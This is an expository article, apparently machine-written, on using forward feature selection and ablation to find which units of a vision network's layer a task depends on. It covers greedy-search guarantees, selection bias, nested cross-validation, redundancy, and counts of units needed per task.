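# Forward feature selection and ablation for finding the units a vision task depends on

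## What it means for a task to depend on units

A deep neural network for vision turns an image into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred or a few thousand, and computes its answer, such as the name of an object, from that list. The same numbers often contain enough information to answer other questions about the image, including ones the network wasn't trained to answer. Forward feature selection and ablation are two ways to find which numbers a given question depends on. Forward selection builds up a small set of numbers that is enough to answer the question. Ablation removes numbers and measures how much worse the answers become. Forward selection comes from statistics, and ablation is similar to lesion studies in neuroscience.

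### One network, three tasks

In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) took a 101-layer face-recognition network trained on 5.7 million images of about 58,000 people. They removed its output classifier and kept the 512 numbers that the layer below produces for each image. They then froze the network's weights and used these numbers to identify the person, classify the face as male or female, and estimate how far the head was turned from the camera. Although the network was trained only on identity, the 512 numbers gave the correct gender for 91.1% of the images and the head angle to within 7.35 degrees, as well as nearly perfect identification.

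They then deleted numbers at random and found that the tasks differed in how many they needed. They scored identification by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the system rates a pair of images of one person as more alike than a pair of images of two people (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). That score was still 0.95 with 16 numbers and 0.72 with two. Gender accuracy declined steadily as they deleted more numbers. Viewpoint estimates were at chance with 32 numbers, and good estimates needed nearly half of the 512.

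### Units, features and readouts

In this field a *unit* is one channel or neuron of a layer, giving one number per image. In a convolutional network, each filter of a layer passes over the whole image and produces a map of its response at every position. That map is a channel. Averaging it over its height *H* and width *W* (a step called pooling) leaves a single number for channel *c*:

*h*(*c*) = (1 / *HW*) × the sum of the responses of *c* over all positions.

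In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) count each channel as one unit, so a network with 512 channels in its last layer has 512 units there. The standard ResNet-50, a convolutional network, has 2,048 units in its last layer.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch by a vector called a token, and updates all the tokens together through a stack of blocks. A unit is one coordinate of the token vector, and the small transformers in common use have 384 of them. To get one value per unit for each image, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, average each coordinate over the patch tokens. Others take the value from an extra token, called CLS, that gathers information about the whole image.

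*Final-layer features* are the activations of the last layer before the output classifier, also called the penultimate layer. Researchers usually look there, though it is often not the best place. Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 vision transformers on 18 datasets, and in 63.7% of the combinations they got higher accuracy from a wider set of activations inside the last block than from the block's output. Any claim about the units a task depends on therefore applies only to one place in one network.

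A *readout* is the simple model that does the task from the features. For a task with several classes, a linear readout computes one score per class,

score(*k*) = *w*(*k*) · *h* + *b*(*k*),

where *h* is the list of unit activations, and it answers with the class that scores highest. Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the offsets *b*, on labelled images, while the network stays frozen. This practice is about as old as deep transfer learning. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2026) traces it to early work by Donahue and colleagues on features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and observes that the main studies since then all fed the full list of features to the readout. They had no occasion to ask which units mattered.

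Researchers keep the readout simple so that they can attribute a good score to the features. But a poor score is then only weak evidence that the features lack the information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case in which one dimension stores two rarely active properties. A simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, but no linear decoder explains more than half of the variance of either.

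A readout with thousands of weights can also fit its training images by chance, so its score has to come from held-out images. Which images to hold out depends on the task. For gender and viewpoint, Parde and colleagues trained on 3,231 identities, tested on the other 300, and rotated the split until every image had been tested. If the same people had appeared in both sets, a readout could have learned the gender of particular people.

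Choosing units adds a second source of error, because a search through many sets will find some that do well on the held-out images by luck. Kohavi and Sommerfield (1995), in *Feature Subset Selection Using the Wrapper Method*, ran such a search on data with random labels. With 100 examples, the estimated accuracy of the best set was 26% too high. A sound experiment therefore needs three groups of images: one to train the readout, one to choose the units, and one, unused until the end, to compute the final score.

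### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The task depends on these units" can mean several things. Here, *A*(*S*) is the held-out accuracy of a readout trained only on a set of units *S*, and *N* is the set of all units in the layer.

- A unit *carries information* about the task if a readout from that unit does better than the best guess made without it.
- A set *S* is *sufficient* if *A*(*S*) reaches a stated share of *A*(*N*), for example 95%.
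- A set *S* is *necessary* if accuracy falls by a stated amount when *S* is gone. With a readout trained again on the remaining units, the fall is *A*(*N*) − *A*(*N* without *S*). With the old readout left as it was, the fall is often larger, so the condition has to be part of the claim.

A unit can carry information about a task without being sufficient to perform it. In the face network, 71.5% of the units respond differently to male and female faces, but gender explains at most about 4% of the variance of any one of them, which is far too little to classify faces by gender from that unit alone.

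A set of units can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found that a random fifth of ResNet-50's final-layer units comes within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Removing that fifth leaves enough units for four more random sets of the same size.

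A necessary unit need not be sufficient, and it may carry no information by itself. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, constructed a case in which a variable is useless alone but useful in combination with another. For a numerical version, let the right answer *y* be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let unit 1 give *y* plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, and let unit 2 give only that same noise. Unit 1 alone is right about 69% of the time, while unit 2 alone is right half the time, no better than guessing. Unit 1 minus unit 2 equals *y* exactly, so the pair is always right, and removing unit 2 lowers accuracy by about 31 percentage points.

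*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to explain the difference between necessary and sufficient components. If an output needs both A and B, breaking either one destroys the output, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If the output needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and breaking just one has no effect. Testing individual components only for sufficiency will therefore miss those in the first case, and testing only for necessity will miss those in the second.

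A readout can also use information that the network itself does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this in a vision transformer trained to count objects. In the last layers, readouts from the tokens of single objects gave the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those tokens with ones from an image with a different count left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, readouts from the same object tokens performed poorly, but replacing the tokens did change the answer. The same doubt applies to the viewpoint task in the face network. Its readout shows that viewpoint is available in the 512 units, but not whether the network uses it to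 recognise people.

### Redundancy and distributed coding

Trained networks often have *redundancy*, meaning that several units carry the same task information. This makes it harder to identify the units a task depends on, because one unit can stand in for another. Doimo and colleagues kept random groups of final-layer units in wide convolutional networks and set the rest to zero, without retraining. In a network with 512 such units, about 100 were enough to classify nearly all of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, and a linear map from those units could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly. They concluded that a wide enough layer splits into groups that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. They found this only in networks that were trained with regularisation (a penalty on large weights) until they made no errors on the training set.

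Kohavi and Sommerfield call a feature strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the best possible classifier worse, and weakly relevant if it helps only when certain other features are absent. In a layer where every unit had an exact copy, no unit would be strongly relevant. Removing any one unit and training a new readout would therefore not reduce performance, and a careless reader might conclude that the task depends on none of the units.

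Real units are seldom exact copies, and redundancy comes in degrees. Guyon and Elisseeff point out that two variables with the same signal and independent noise are still more useful together than alone, because averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √2. Correlation between units is also a poor guide to redundancy. In the face network, 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17 in absolute value, and Parde and colleagues inferred that the units supply different cues to identity rather than repeating one. That seems right, but nearly any 16 units identified people about as well as any other 16, so the units could still replace one another for this task.

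The other property is *distributed coding*, in which many units each carry a little of the information and only their combination is reliable. In a sparse code, by contrast, a few units are highly informative. The face network has elements of both. Identity explains 69% of the average unit's variance, gender less than half a percent and viewpoint 0.2%, and the same units carry all three kinds of information. Parde and colleagues found the tasks much better separated along principal components, which are weighted combinations of all the units. They argued that single units are arbitrary axes with no meaning of their own.

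Shi and colleagues explain this geometrically. If two units each respond to one property, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both properties without losing any information. A search for the units behind a task can therefore return many units even when the task uses a single direction. This is a serious objection to working with units at all. The case for doing so is mostly practical, since researchers can delete units from a network, count them, and compare them with recordings from neurons.

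### Why people ask, and what the two procedures offer

Which claim matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a smaller network for a phone needs only a sufficient set. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe this as the main aim of research on pruning, which removes parts of a network to save computation. Nanda and colleagues found that the accuracy lost with fewer units came mostly from a few classes, so a single accuracy figure can be misleading even for this purpose.

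Removing an unwanted ability, such as recognising faces, is more demanding. Shi and colleagues count unlearning and targeted editing among the uses of interpretability methods. The removed units have to be necessary in the stricter sense, meaning that a new readout trained on the remaining units also fails. Otherwise, anyone with access to the features could restore the ability by training a new readout.

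When explaining behaviour, the scale of measurement matters a good deal. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that deleting one unit barely changes accuracy averaged over all classes but can sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes. Many explanations show only that certain units carry information, and the other two claims need separate tests. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024), for example, sorts final-layer units into face units, object units and units sensitive to both, according to how their activations correlate with correct answers.

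The remaining motive is comparison with brains, where "necessary" and "sufficient" take on different meanings. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a network with brain-like regions and calls its face-selective units both sufficient and necessary for face perception. "Necessary" refers to the effect of suppressing the top 10% of these units. "Sufficient" means that driving 15% of them made the model report a face for nearly every stimulus. This test shows only that the units can cause a response, so a set of units could pass it without holding enough detail to tell one face from another.

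Forward selection tests whether a set of units is sufficient for the task. It starts with no units and, at each step, adds the one that most improves the readout on held-out images. If it reaches the required accuracy with 50 units, then those 50 are enough, although there may be a smaller set that the search did not find. The result gives no information about the units left out. Ablation tests whether units are necessary, and redundancy is what most often weakens this test. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) attributes the robustness of the network it examines to features represented in more than one unit.

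When units in the face network were deleted at random, nearly half had to remain for viewpoint to be read out. Forward selection could show whether a few dozen well-chosen units would work as well. Removing those units and training a new readout on the rest would then show whether information about viewpoint was confined to them.

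## How forward feature selection works

Statisticians have used forward selection to choose variables for regression since the 1960s. In a vision network, the variables are the activations of the units in one layer. The network stays frozen, so an experimenter can compute the activations once for each image, store them, and run the whole search on the stored values.

### The procedure

With the images divided into training, validation and test sets, the search through a layer of *n* units runs as follows.

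1. Begin with an empty set *S*.
2. For each unit outside *S*, train a readout on the training images from that unit together with the units in *S*.
3. Measure the accuracy of each of these readouts on the validation images. Add to *S* the unit whose readout scored highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies, for example until accuracy reaches 95% of what a readout from all *n* units achieves.
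5. Train a final readout on the chosen units and measure its accuracy once on the test images.

Step 2 trains each readout from scratch, so the weights of the units already in *S* can change whenever the search adds another unit. But the search never removes a unit from *S*, even if later additions make it less useful, which is why computer scientists call it greedy.

The version common in statistics, used in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017), adds the variable that most reduces the squared error on the training data and uses validation data only to decide how many variables to keep. This takes much less computation, and it is reasonable because all the sets compared within one step have the same size, so none gains an advantage from having more weights to fit.

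This algorithm has many names. *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* (Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues, 2011) lists orthogonal least squares, order recursive matching pursuit and optimized orthogonal matching pursuit as names for what statisticians call forward selection. Some authors also call it orthogonal matching pursuit, which is properly the name of an algorithm described below that needs less computation.

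### An example with three units

Suppose the task is to estimate a quantity *s*, such as the angle of a head, that varies across images with variance 1. The layer has three units:

- *A* = *s* + *n*, where *n* is noise with variance 4
- *B* = *n*, the same noise alone
- *C* = *s* + *m*, where *m* is noise with variance 1

*s*, *n* and *m* are independent and have mean zero. The score is *R*², the share of the variance of *s* that a linear readout explains. For a single unit, *R*² is the unit's squared covariance with *s* divided by the unit's variance, which gives 1/5 = 0.2 for *A*, 0 for *B* and 1/2 = 0.5 for *C*.

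Forward selection therefore takes *C* first, then compares adding *A* with adding *B*. *A* is a second, noisier measurement of *s*. The best combination of *A* and *C* leaves an unexplained variance of 1/(1 + 1/1 + 1/4) = 0.444, so *R*² rises to 0.556. *B* contains no information about *s* or the noise in *C*, so adding it leaves *R*² at 0.5. The search takes *A* and ends with an *R*² of 0.556.

The best pair is *A* and *B*, because *A* − *B* = *s* and a readout from these two units explains all of the variance. Forward selection misses the pair because *B* doesn't improve the readout until *A* is in the set. Statisticians call a noise-cancelling variable like *B* a suppressor.

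A third step would add *B*, and the readout would then give *C* a weight of zero. The search would reach a perfect score with three units when two are enough.

### Cost and shortcuts

The first step trains *n* readouts, the second *n* − 1, and so on. Choosing *k* units takes

*kn* − *k*(*k* − 1)/2

fits. For 50 units out of 2,048 that is 101,175 fits, or about 28 hours at one second each. Scoring each candidate by tenfold cross-validation instead of on one validation set multiplies the number by ten.

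Trying every possible set is infeasible, since there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 50 units from 2,048. Even choosing 8 variables from 100 gives about 186 billion possible sets. Hastie and colleagues solved one problem of that size in about three minutes with a modern optimisation program, but the program usually needed an hour or more. On problems with 100 variables and 500 observations, forward selection produced the whole sequence of sets, from 1 to 50 variables, in less than a second on average.

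It was that fast because a linear regression readout doesn't have to be refitted for every candidate. After each step, the program subtracts from every remaining unit the part that the chosen units can predict. It does the same to the target, which leaves the *residual*, the part of the target that the chosen units fail to explain. If *r* is the residual and *u* is what remains of a candidate unit, both listed over all training images, then adding that unit reduces the squared error by

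(*r* · *u*)² / (*u* · *u*).

Each candidate requires one such calculation, and the whole search takes about as much computation as a single regression on all the units. For a task with several classes, one can code each class as a column of zeros and ones and add up the reductions over the columns.

*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to choose among the layers of pretrained networks. The method first removes from each candidate layer whatever the chosen layers already contain. It then fits the candidate to the residual with ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and still has an exact formula for the solution. The score also favours layers whose activations vary about equally in all directions, because readouts from such layers are more stable. The method selects whole layers, so the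 results don't show which units matter, but the same calculation would work for units.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) is simpler still. At each step it computes the residual, adds the unit whose activations have the largest absolute covariance with it, and fits one new readout. Choosing 50 units therefore takes 50 fits. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) describes a general form that also works for logistic regression, the standard readout for classification. For a yes-or-no task, the residual on each image is the label (1 or 0) minus the current readout's predicted probability that the label is 1.

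OMP and forward selection can disagree when units are correlated. As Soussen and colleagues explain, forward selection takes the part of each candidate that the chosen units cannot predict and rescales it to a standard length before comparing it with the residual. OMP leaves out the rescaling, so it undervalues a unit that is mostly predictable from the chosen ones. In the three-unit example, with every unit scaled to variance 1 and *A* already in the set, the absolute covariance with the residual is 0.4 for *B* and 0.57 for *C*. OMP therefore adds *C* and reaches an *R*² of 0.556, while forward selection adds *B* and reaches 1.

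The scale of the units matters for OMP too. Doubling a unit's activations doubles its OMP score but doesn't change which unit forward selection with a least-squares readout would choose. Anyone who uses OMP on a network layer should therefore first give all units the same variance. Soussen and colleagues also proved that some collections of variables contain subsets that OMP can never recover, a problem forward selection doesn't have. Neither algorithm was consistently better in their simulations.

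A third shortcut is to replace the readout with a score that needs no training. *A geometric approach for accelerating neural networks designed for classification problems* (Saffar, Kalhor and Habibnia, 2024) uses forward selection on the filters of a convolutional network to make the network smaller. Its score, the separation index, is the share of images whose nearest neighbour, judged by the chosen filters' outputs, belongs to the same class. Selection stops when the index is within a set percentage, at most 2%, of its value for all the filters in the layer. Because the index measures how well a nearest-neighbour classifier would do, the chosen filters may not be the best set for a linear readout.

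### How close the search comes to the best set

Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the score of the best set of the same size if the score never falls when a unit is added and is *submodular*. A submodular score has diminishing returns, meaning that a unit never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller set inside it. *R*² on the training data never falls when a unit is added, but it isn't submodular in general. In the example, *B* adds nothing to the empty set but adds 0.8 to the set containing *A*.

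Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, extended the guarantee to scores that come close to diminishing returns. They define a *submodularity ratio*, γ. Take a set *L* of units that the search has chosen and a set *T* of up to *k* other units. Add up the gains from adding each member of *T* to *L* separately, and divide by the gain from adding all of *T* at once:

[sum over *c* in *T* of (*R*²(*L* with *c*) − *R*²(*L*))] / [*R*²(*L* with *T*) − *R*²(*L*)].

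The ratio γ is the smallest value of this fraction over all such *L* and *T*. It is low when some group of units is worth much more together than its members are worth one by one. Das and Kempe proved that

*R*²(greedy set of *k*) ≥ (1 − *e*^−γ) × *R*²(best set of *k*).

The proof tracks the gap between the best set's score and the current score. Adding the whole best set to the current one would close the gap. By the definition of γ, the separate gains of its members add up to at least γ times the gap. There are at most *k* members, so at least one of them must close at least γ/*k* of the gap by itself, and the greedy step closes at least as much. After *k* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − γ/*k*)^*k* of the original, which is less than *e*^−γ.

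In the three-unit example, the ratio is lowest when *L* contains only *C* and *T* contains *A* and *B*. *A* adds 0.056 on its own and *B* adds 0, but together they add 0.5. So γ is 1/9, which guarantees only 10.5% of the best score. The search reached 55.6%.

Forward selection also did better than its guarantee on real data. Das and Kempe compared it with exhaustive search on Boston house prices (15 variables), life expectancy in 65 countries (29 variables) and artificial data (29 variables), choosing between two and eight variables each time. Forward selection was optimal or nearly so in every case, and OMP was slightly worse. On the two real data sets, γ was mostly below 0.4, which guarantees only about a third of the best score or less. When they ignored groups of variables that could add little to the current score, γ rose to about 0.8 or more, which explained much of the difference between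 the guarantee and the results.

Earlier guarantees depended on the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which approaches zero when two variables are near copies, so they are almost useless for a redundant network layer. Das and Kempe showed that γ is never below the corresponding eigenvalue and can be far above it. In their data, it was about five times larger on average. Pairs like *A* and *B* are a greater danger to a greedy search than near copies, which do little harm unless the task depends on the small difference between them.

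Several things weaken the guarantee in practice. γ is a minimum over so many sets that nobody can compute it exactly for 50 units out of 2,048. The theorem also concerns the fit to the data used for the search, and Das and Kempe didn't hold out any test data. Finally, the theorem is about *R*², while most vision tasks use accuracy. Elenberg and colleagues extended it to the likelihood that logistic regression maximises, with a ratio that depends on how strongly the likelihood curves in different directions. Accuracy has no such guarantee, since it can stay flat while the search adds several units and then jump when it adds another.

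It isn't clear that a better search would help much. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder had found forward selection much less accurate than finding the best possible subset. Hastie and colleagues traced the difference to how that study had chosen the number of variables for forward selection. When they used validation data to choose the number for both methods, the two predicted about equally well. With noisy data, both did worse than a method that shrinks the weights towards zero. The subset that best fits the training data is partly fitted to noise, so finding it exactly has limited value for prediction.

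### When to stop

Adding a unit never worsens a least-squares readout's fit to the training images, so the training score can't be used to decide when to stop. The simplest rules are to fix the number of units in advance or to stop when the selected units reach a stated percentage of the full layer's performance. The second rule is better for claims about sufficiency, because the definition of sufficiency includes that percentage.

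Another common rule stops when the next unit adds less than some minimum. This can end the search too early. In the three-unit example, a minimum gain of 0.1 in *R*² would stop the search after *C*, because *A* adds only 0.056, and the search would miss the gain of 0.444 at the following step. A very small minimum can let the search run too long. An accuracy of 90% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about one percentage point, so noise alone will often produce a gain of a tenth of a point. It is safer to run the search well past the likely stopping point and then choose the number of units from the whole curve of validation scores.

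Statisticians also use formulas that subtract a penalty for each variable, such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Forward selection used AIC in the earlier comparison, where it did poorly. This is probably because the usual penalty is calculated as if the *k* variables had been chosen before anyone saw the data. Hastie and colleagues measured how much freedom each method has to fit noise, and found that forward selection with *k* variables has considerably more than a model with *k* fixed variables. Searching for variables is also a way of fitting the data, but the usual penalty counts only the final weights.

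### Selection bias

Selection bias is the part of the winning score that comes from luck, and its size depends on the number of validation images. Suppose that none of 2,048 units carried any information about a task with two equally common classes. On 1,000 validation images, the units would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If their errors were independent, the best unit would score about 55%. With 50,000 validation images, it would score only about 50.8%, so selection bias is most serious for tasks with few labelled images.

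By the time the search has chosen 50 units, it has compared 101,175 readouts on the same validation images. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of chemical prediction models, notes that the size of the selection bias depends on the data, the modelling technique and the number of models inspected. Subtracting a fixed amount from the validation score therefore can't correct for it.

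The worst mistake is to choose the units using all the images and then cross-validate only the readout, because every held-out image has already influenced the choice of units. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, cite earlier work showing that this can give estimated error rates close to zero on data where the classes don't differ. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, a paper on choosing genes for diagnosis, contrasts this with a less severe mistake, in which researchers build the candidate sets from training data but use the validation data both to pick the best set and to estimate its performance. Reporting the validation score from step 3 as the final result repeats this second mistake, and the search has used the validation images at every step.

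Even a small amount of selection can make the estimated error too low. Varma and Simon generated data sets of 40 samples in two classes, with 6,000 features that were pure noise, so the true error was 50%. For one type of classifier, they did the feature selection correctly, choosing three features again each time they left a sample out, and used the cross-validation score only to tune two settings. The best settings still had an estimated error below 30% in 38% of the data sets.

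Their remedy was *nested cross-validation*, which puts the entire search inside another loop. For forward selection it works like this:

1. Divide the images into, say, five parts and set one part aside.
2. Run the complete search on the other four, including the choice of *k*, with a separate cross-validation inside those four parts to score the candidates.
3. Test the resulting readout on the part set aside.
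4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside in turn, and average the five results.

In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation gave error estimates very close to the error on independent data. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea further back, to the statistician Stone. With five parts in each loop, choosing 50 units out of 2,048 takes about 2.5 million fits, which is hardly practical without one of the shortcuts. When images are plentiful, a single untouched test set can be used to estimate the error instead.

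Nested cross-validation estimates how well the procedure works, rather than how well one particular set of units works. Each of the five rounds runs its own search, and these searches usually return five different sets.

### Why the chosen set changes between runs

Suppose two useful units are near copies of each other. Their scores differ by less than the noise, so the search's choice between them depends on which images are in the sample, and a different sample could easily reverse it. Once one is in the set, the other adds almost nothing and is left out. Every later step depends on the units already chosen, so one reversal can change many later choices.

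Two runs of forward selection can choose very different units even when both solve the task. If a layer had 50 groups of ten interchangeable units and a task needed one unit from each group, forward selection would solve the task perfectly every time, but two runs would share only 5 of their 50 units on average. Doimo and colleagues found groups of equivalent units in wide networks, which suggests that this example isn't far-fetched.

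Chance differences like these also affect comparisons between tasks. If the sets for face recognition and object recognition share few units, the tasks may use different units, or the search may have picked different copies of the same ones. Running the search several times on one task, with different images each time, shows how much the sets differ by chance.

Geneticists ran into this problem early because they often have thousands of correlated genes and few patients. *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis* describes two studies that searched the same data for genes that distinguish two types of leukemia. One study scored genes without a classifier and selected 50, while the other chose genes by how well a classifier performed with them and selected 8. In *Evaluation of gene importance in microarray data based upon probability of selection*, Fu and Fu-Liu (2005) proposed repeating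 the selection on different combinations of samples and judging each gene by how often it is selected.

Counting how often each unit appears works well for units that have no substitute but fails for redundant ones. In the imaginary layer above, every unit would appear in about 10% of runs and look unimportant, although the task fails without its group. One solution is to sort correlated units into groups first and count how often each group appears.

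### Related methods, and which of them search step by step

Writers use "greedy" loosely. Das and Kempe and Elenberg and colleagues both count as greedy an algorithm they call Oblivious, which scores each unit alone and keeps the *k* best. A stepwise search rescores the remaining units after each change to the set. Oblivious isn't stepwise, because it never measures what a unit adds to the others. If the best unit has nine copies and *k* is at least 10, Oblivious selects all ten.

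*Ranking by readout weight* scales the units to equal variance, trains one readout on all of them, and keeps the units with the largest weights. It isn't stepwise, so it needs only one fit. It gets the three-unit example right because the full readout gives *C* a weight of zero. But it handles copies badly, because a ridge readout divides the weight equally among identical units. A unit with nine copies gets a tenth of the weight it would have alone and may rank below much less useful units.

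*Backward elimination* is a true stepwise search that starts with all the units and, at each step, drops the one whose removal harms performance least. In the example, it drops *C* first, with no loss of performance, and keeps the right pair. Going from 2,048 units down to 50 takes about 2.1 million fits, roughly twenty times as many as forward selection. Recursive feature elimination is a variant that needs less computation because it trains only one readout per step and drops the units with the smallest weights. Roffo, Melzi and colleagues (2020) note in *Infinite Feature Selection* that its results can become unstable depending on how many features it drops at a time. Other methods alternate forward and backward steps. In the example, one could add *C*, *A* and *B* and then remove *C*.

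*Penalty methods* choose the units and fit the readout in a single optimisation. The lasso, or L1 penalty, minimises

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights).

This sets many weights to exactly zero, and the units with nonzero weights are selected. Lowering λ gradually tends to bring units in one after another, although the lasso isn't a stepwise search. With the example's units scaled to equal variance, *C* comes in first, then *A*, then *B*, so the lasso picks the same wrong pair as forward selection. The experimenter controls the number of units only indirectly, through λ. The penalty also shrinks the weights that remain, and in the simulations by Hastie and colleagues, the lasso needed many more variables than forward selection to predict well. A relaxed version, which undoes some or all of this shrinkage after selection, usually needed about as few variables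 as forward selection and was the most accurate method overall.

A readout for several classes has one weight per class for each unit, and the lasso can set some of these to zero while keeping others. The unit then stays in the set. The *group lasso* treats all the weights of one unit as a group and penalises the length of the group:

λ × sum over units *c* of √(*w*(1, *c*)² + *w*(2, *c*)² + … ),

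where *w*(*k*, *c*) is the weight of unit *c* for class *k*. It removes a unit from all classes or from none, which makes it the more suitable penalty for choosing units.

*Filters* score units without training a readout. Many use mutual information, which measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Unlike a correlation, it detects nonlinear relationships. Ranjbar Alvar and Bajić (2024), in *Compressive Feature Selection for Remote Visual Multi-Task Inference*, applied such a filter to 256 channels of a network that labels the objects in street scenes, estimates depth and reconstructs the input image. They scored each channel separately against each task's output, sorted the channels once per task and kept the top ones, so this is a ranking rather than a stepwise search. When they kept half of the channels, this ranking worked much better for reconstruction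 than one based on the size of the activations, but slightly worse for labeling and depth estimation.

Some mutual-information filters do work step by step. The best known is minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). At each step, it scores every remaining unit by the information the unit has about the label, minus a penalty for the information it shares with the units already chosen, and adds the unit with the highest score. The penalty keeps out copies, but it also counts against suppressors such as *B*, which is useful only through the noise it shares with *A*.

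The table compares the methods on choosing 50 of 2,048 units and on choosing two units in the example, with all units scaled to equal variance.

| Method | Readout fits for 50 of 2,048 units | Stepwise search? | Pair chosen in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward selection | 101,175 | Yes | *C*, *A* |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 50 | Yes | *C*, *A* |
| Scoring each unit alone (Oblivious) | 2,048 | No | *C*, *A* |
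| Ranking by readout weight | 1 | No | *A*, *B* |
| Backward elimination | 2,096,901 | Yes | *A*, *B* |
| Recursive feature elimination, one unit at a time | 1,998 | Yes | *A*, *B* |
| Lasso | One per value of λ | No | *C*, *A* |
| Ranking by mutual information | None | No | *C*, *A* |
| mRMR | None | Yes | *C*, *A* |

The three methods that find the right pair all start from a readout of the full layer, which includes both *B* and the other unit in the pair, so they need enough images to train that readout well. With fewer images than units, a linear regression can fit the training labels perfectly in infinitely many ways, and the weights depend on the penalty as much as on the task. Forward selection starts with readouts from one or two units, which can be trained reliably on even a few hundred images.

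## How many units a task needs

Forward selection returns one set of units for each size, and each set has a score. Plotting the scores against the number of units gives a *performance curve*, which usually rises steeply at first and then flattens. A ranking of the units or random sets of increasing size can also be used to plot a curve. Saying that a task needs 50 units means picking a point on one of these curves, and different reasonable choices can give very different numbers.

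### Turning a curve into a number

Let *A*(*k*) be the performance of a readout from the *k* units that some method chooses, and let *A*(all) be the performance with the whole layer. For a threshold τ, such as 0.9 for 90% of full performance, the set size is

*k*(τ) = the smallest *k* for which *A*(*k*) ≥ τ × *A*(all).

Saffar and colleagues published part of a curve that shows how much the threshold matters. They ran forward selection on 768 feature maps from a late layer of Inception V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The task was to tell cats from dogs, with 2,000 training images. Each map was a 3 × 3 grid, so every step added nine numbers instead of one. Their score was the nearest-neighbour separation index, which would be about 0.5 by chance if the two classes are equally common.

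The best single map scored 0.759, two maps 0.831, three 0.842, five 0.854 and ten 0.882. Ten maps therefore matched the whole layer, which scored 0.88. The search continued until three further maps brought practically no gain. That happened after 34 steps, at an index of 0.916, and by the 37th map the index had fallen to 0.914.

The table applies several thresholds to this curve. The last two columns measure performance from chance level *c* instead of from zero, so the condition becomes *A*(*k*) − *c* ≥ τ × (*A*(all) − *c*).

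| Threshold | Index needed, counting from zero | Maps | Index needed, counting from chance | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.440 | 0 | 0.690 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.792 | 2 | 0.842 | 3 |
| 95% | 0.836 | 3 | 0.861 | 6 to 10 |
| 100% | 0.880 | 6 to 10 | 0.880 | 6 to 10 |

Measuring the 50% threshold from zero makes no sense here, because guessing already meets it. With many classes, chance is close to zero, so measuring from zero and measuring from chance give nearly the same result.

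The figure of 34 is much larger than any number in the table because the stopping rule is meant to find the top of the curve. It is also the least certain, since reaching it took 25,551 comparisons on the same images, and some of the rise from 0.88 to 0.916 is probably luck. Classification accuracy is better evidence. A small classifier on the 34 maps got 92.2% of test images right, against 91.6% for a far larger classifier on the full network's features. With about 1,000 held-out images, this difference could easily be chance. The 34 maps are enough for the task, but the experiment doesn't show that they are better than the whole layer, or that the task needs so many.

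### Counts for twenty kinds of object

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) made an early count of the units a task needs. They wanted to know whether convolutional networks contain "grandmother cells", units that respond to only one kind of object. They took the 256 filters in conv-5, the fifth and last convolutional layer of an early ImageNet network, and kept each filter's largest response to each image. The images were cropped objects from PASCAL, a collection with 20 classes.

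For each class, they trained a linear classifier on all 256 filters and ranked the filters by the size of their weights. They then trained a new classifier on the top *k* filters for various *k*. Ranking by readout weight handles filters that are near copies of each other badly, so a stepwise search might reach the same performance with fewer filters.

The table shows some of their counts for the network before any further training on PASCAL.

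| Class | Filters for 50% of full performance | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

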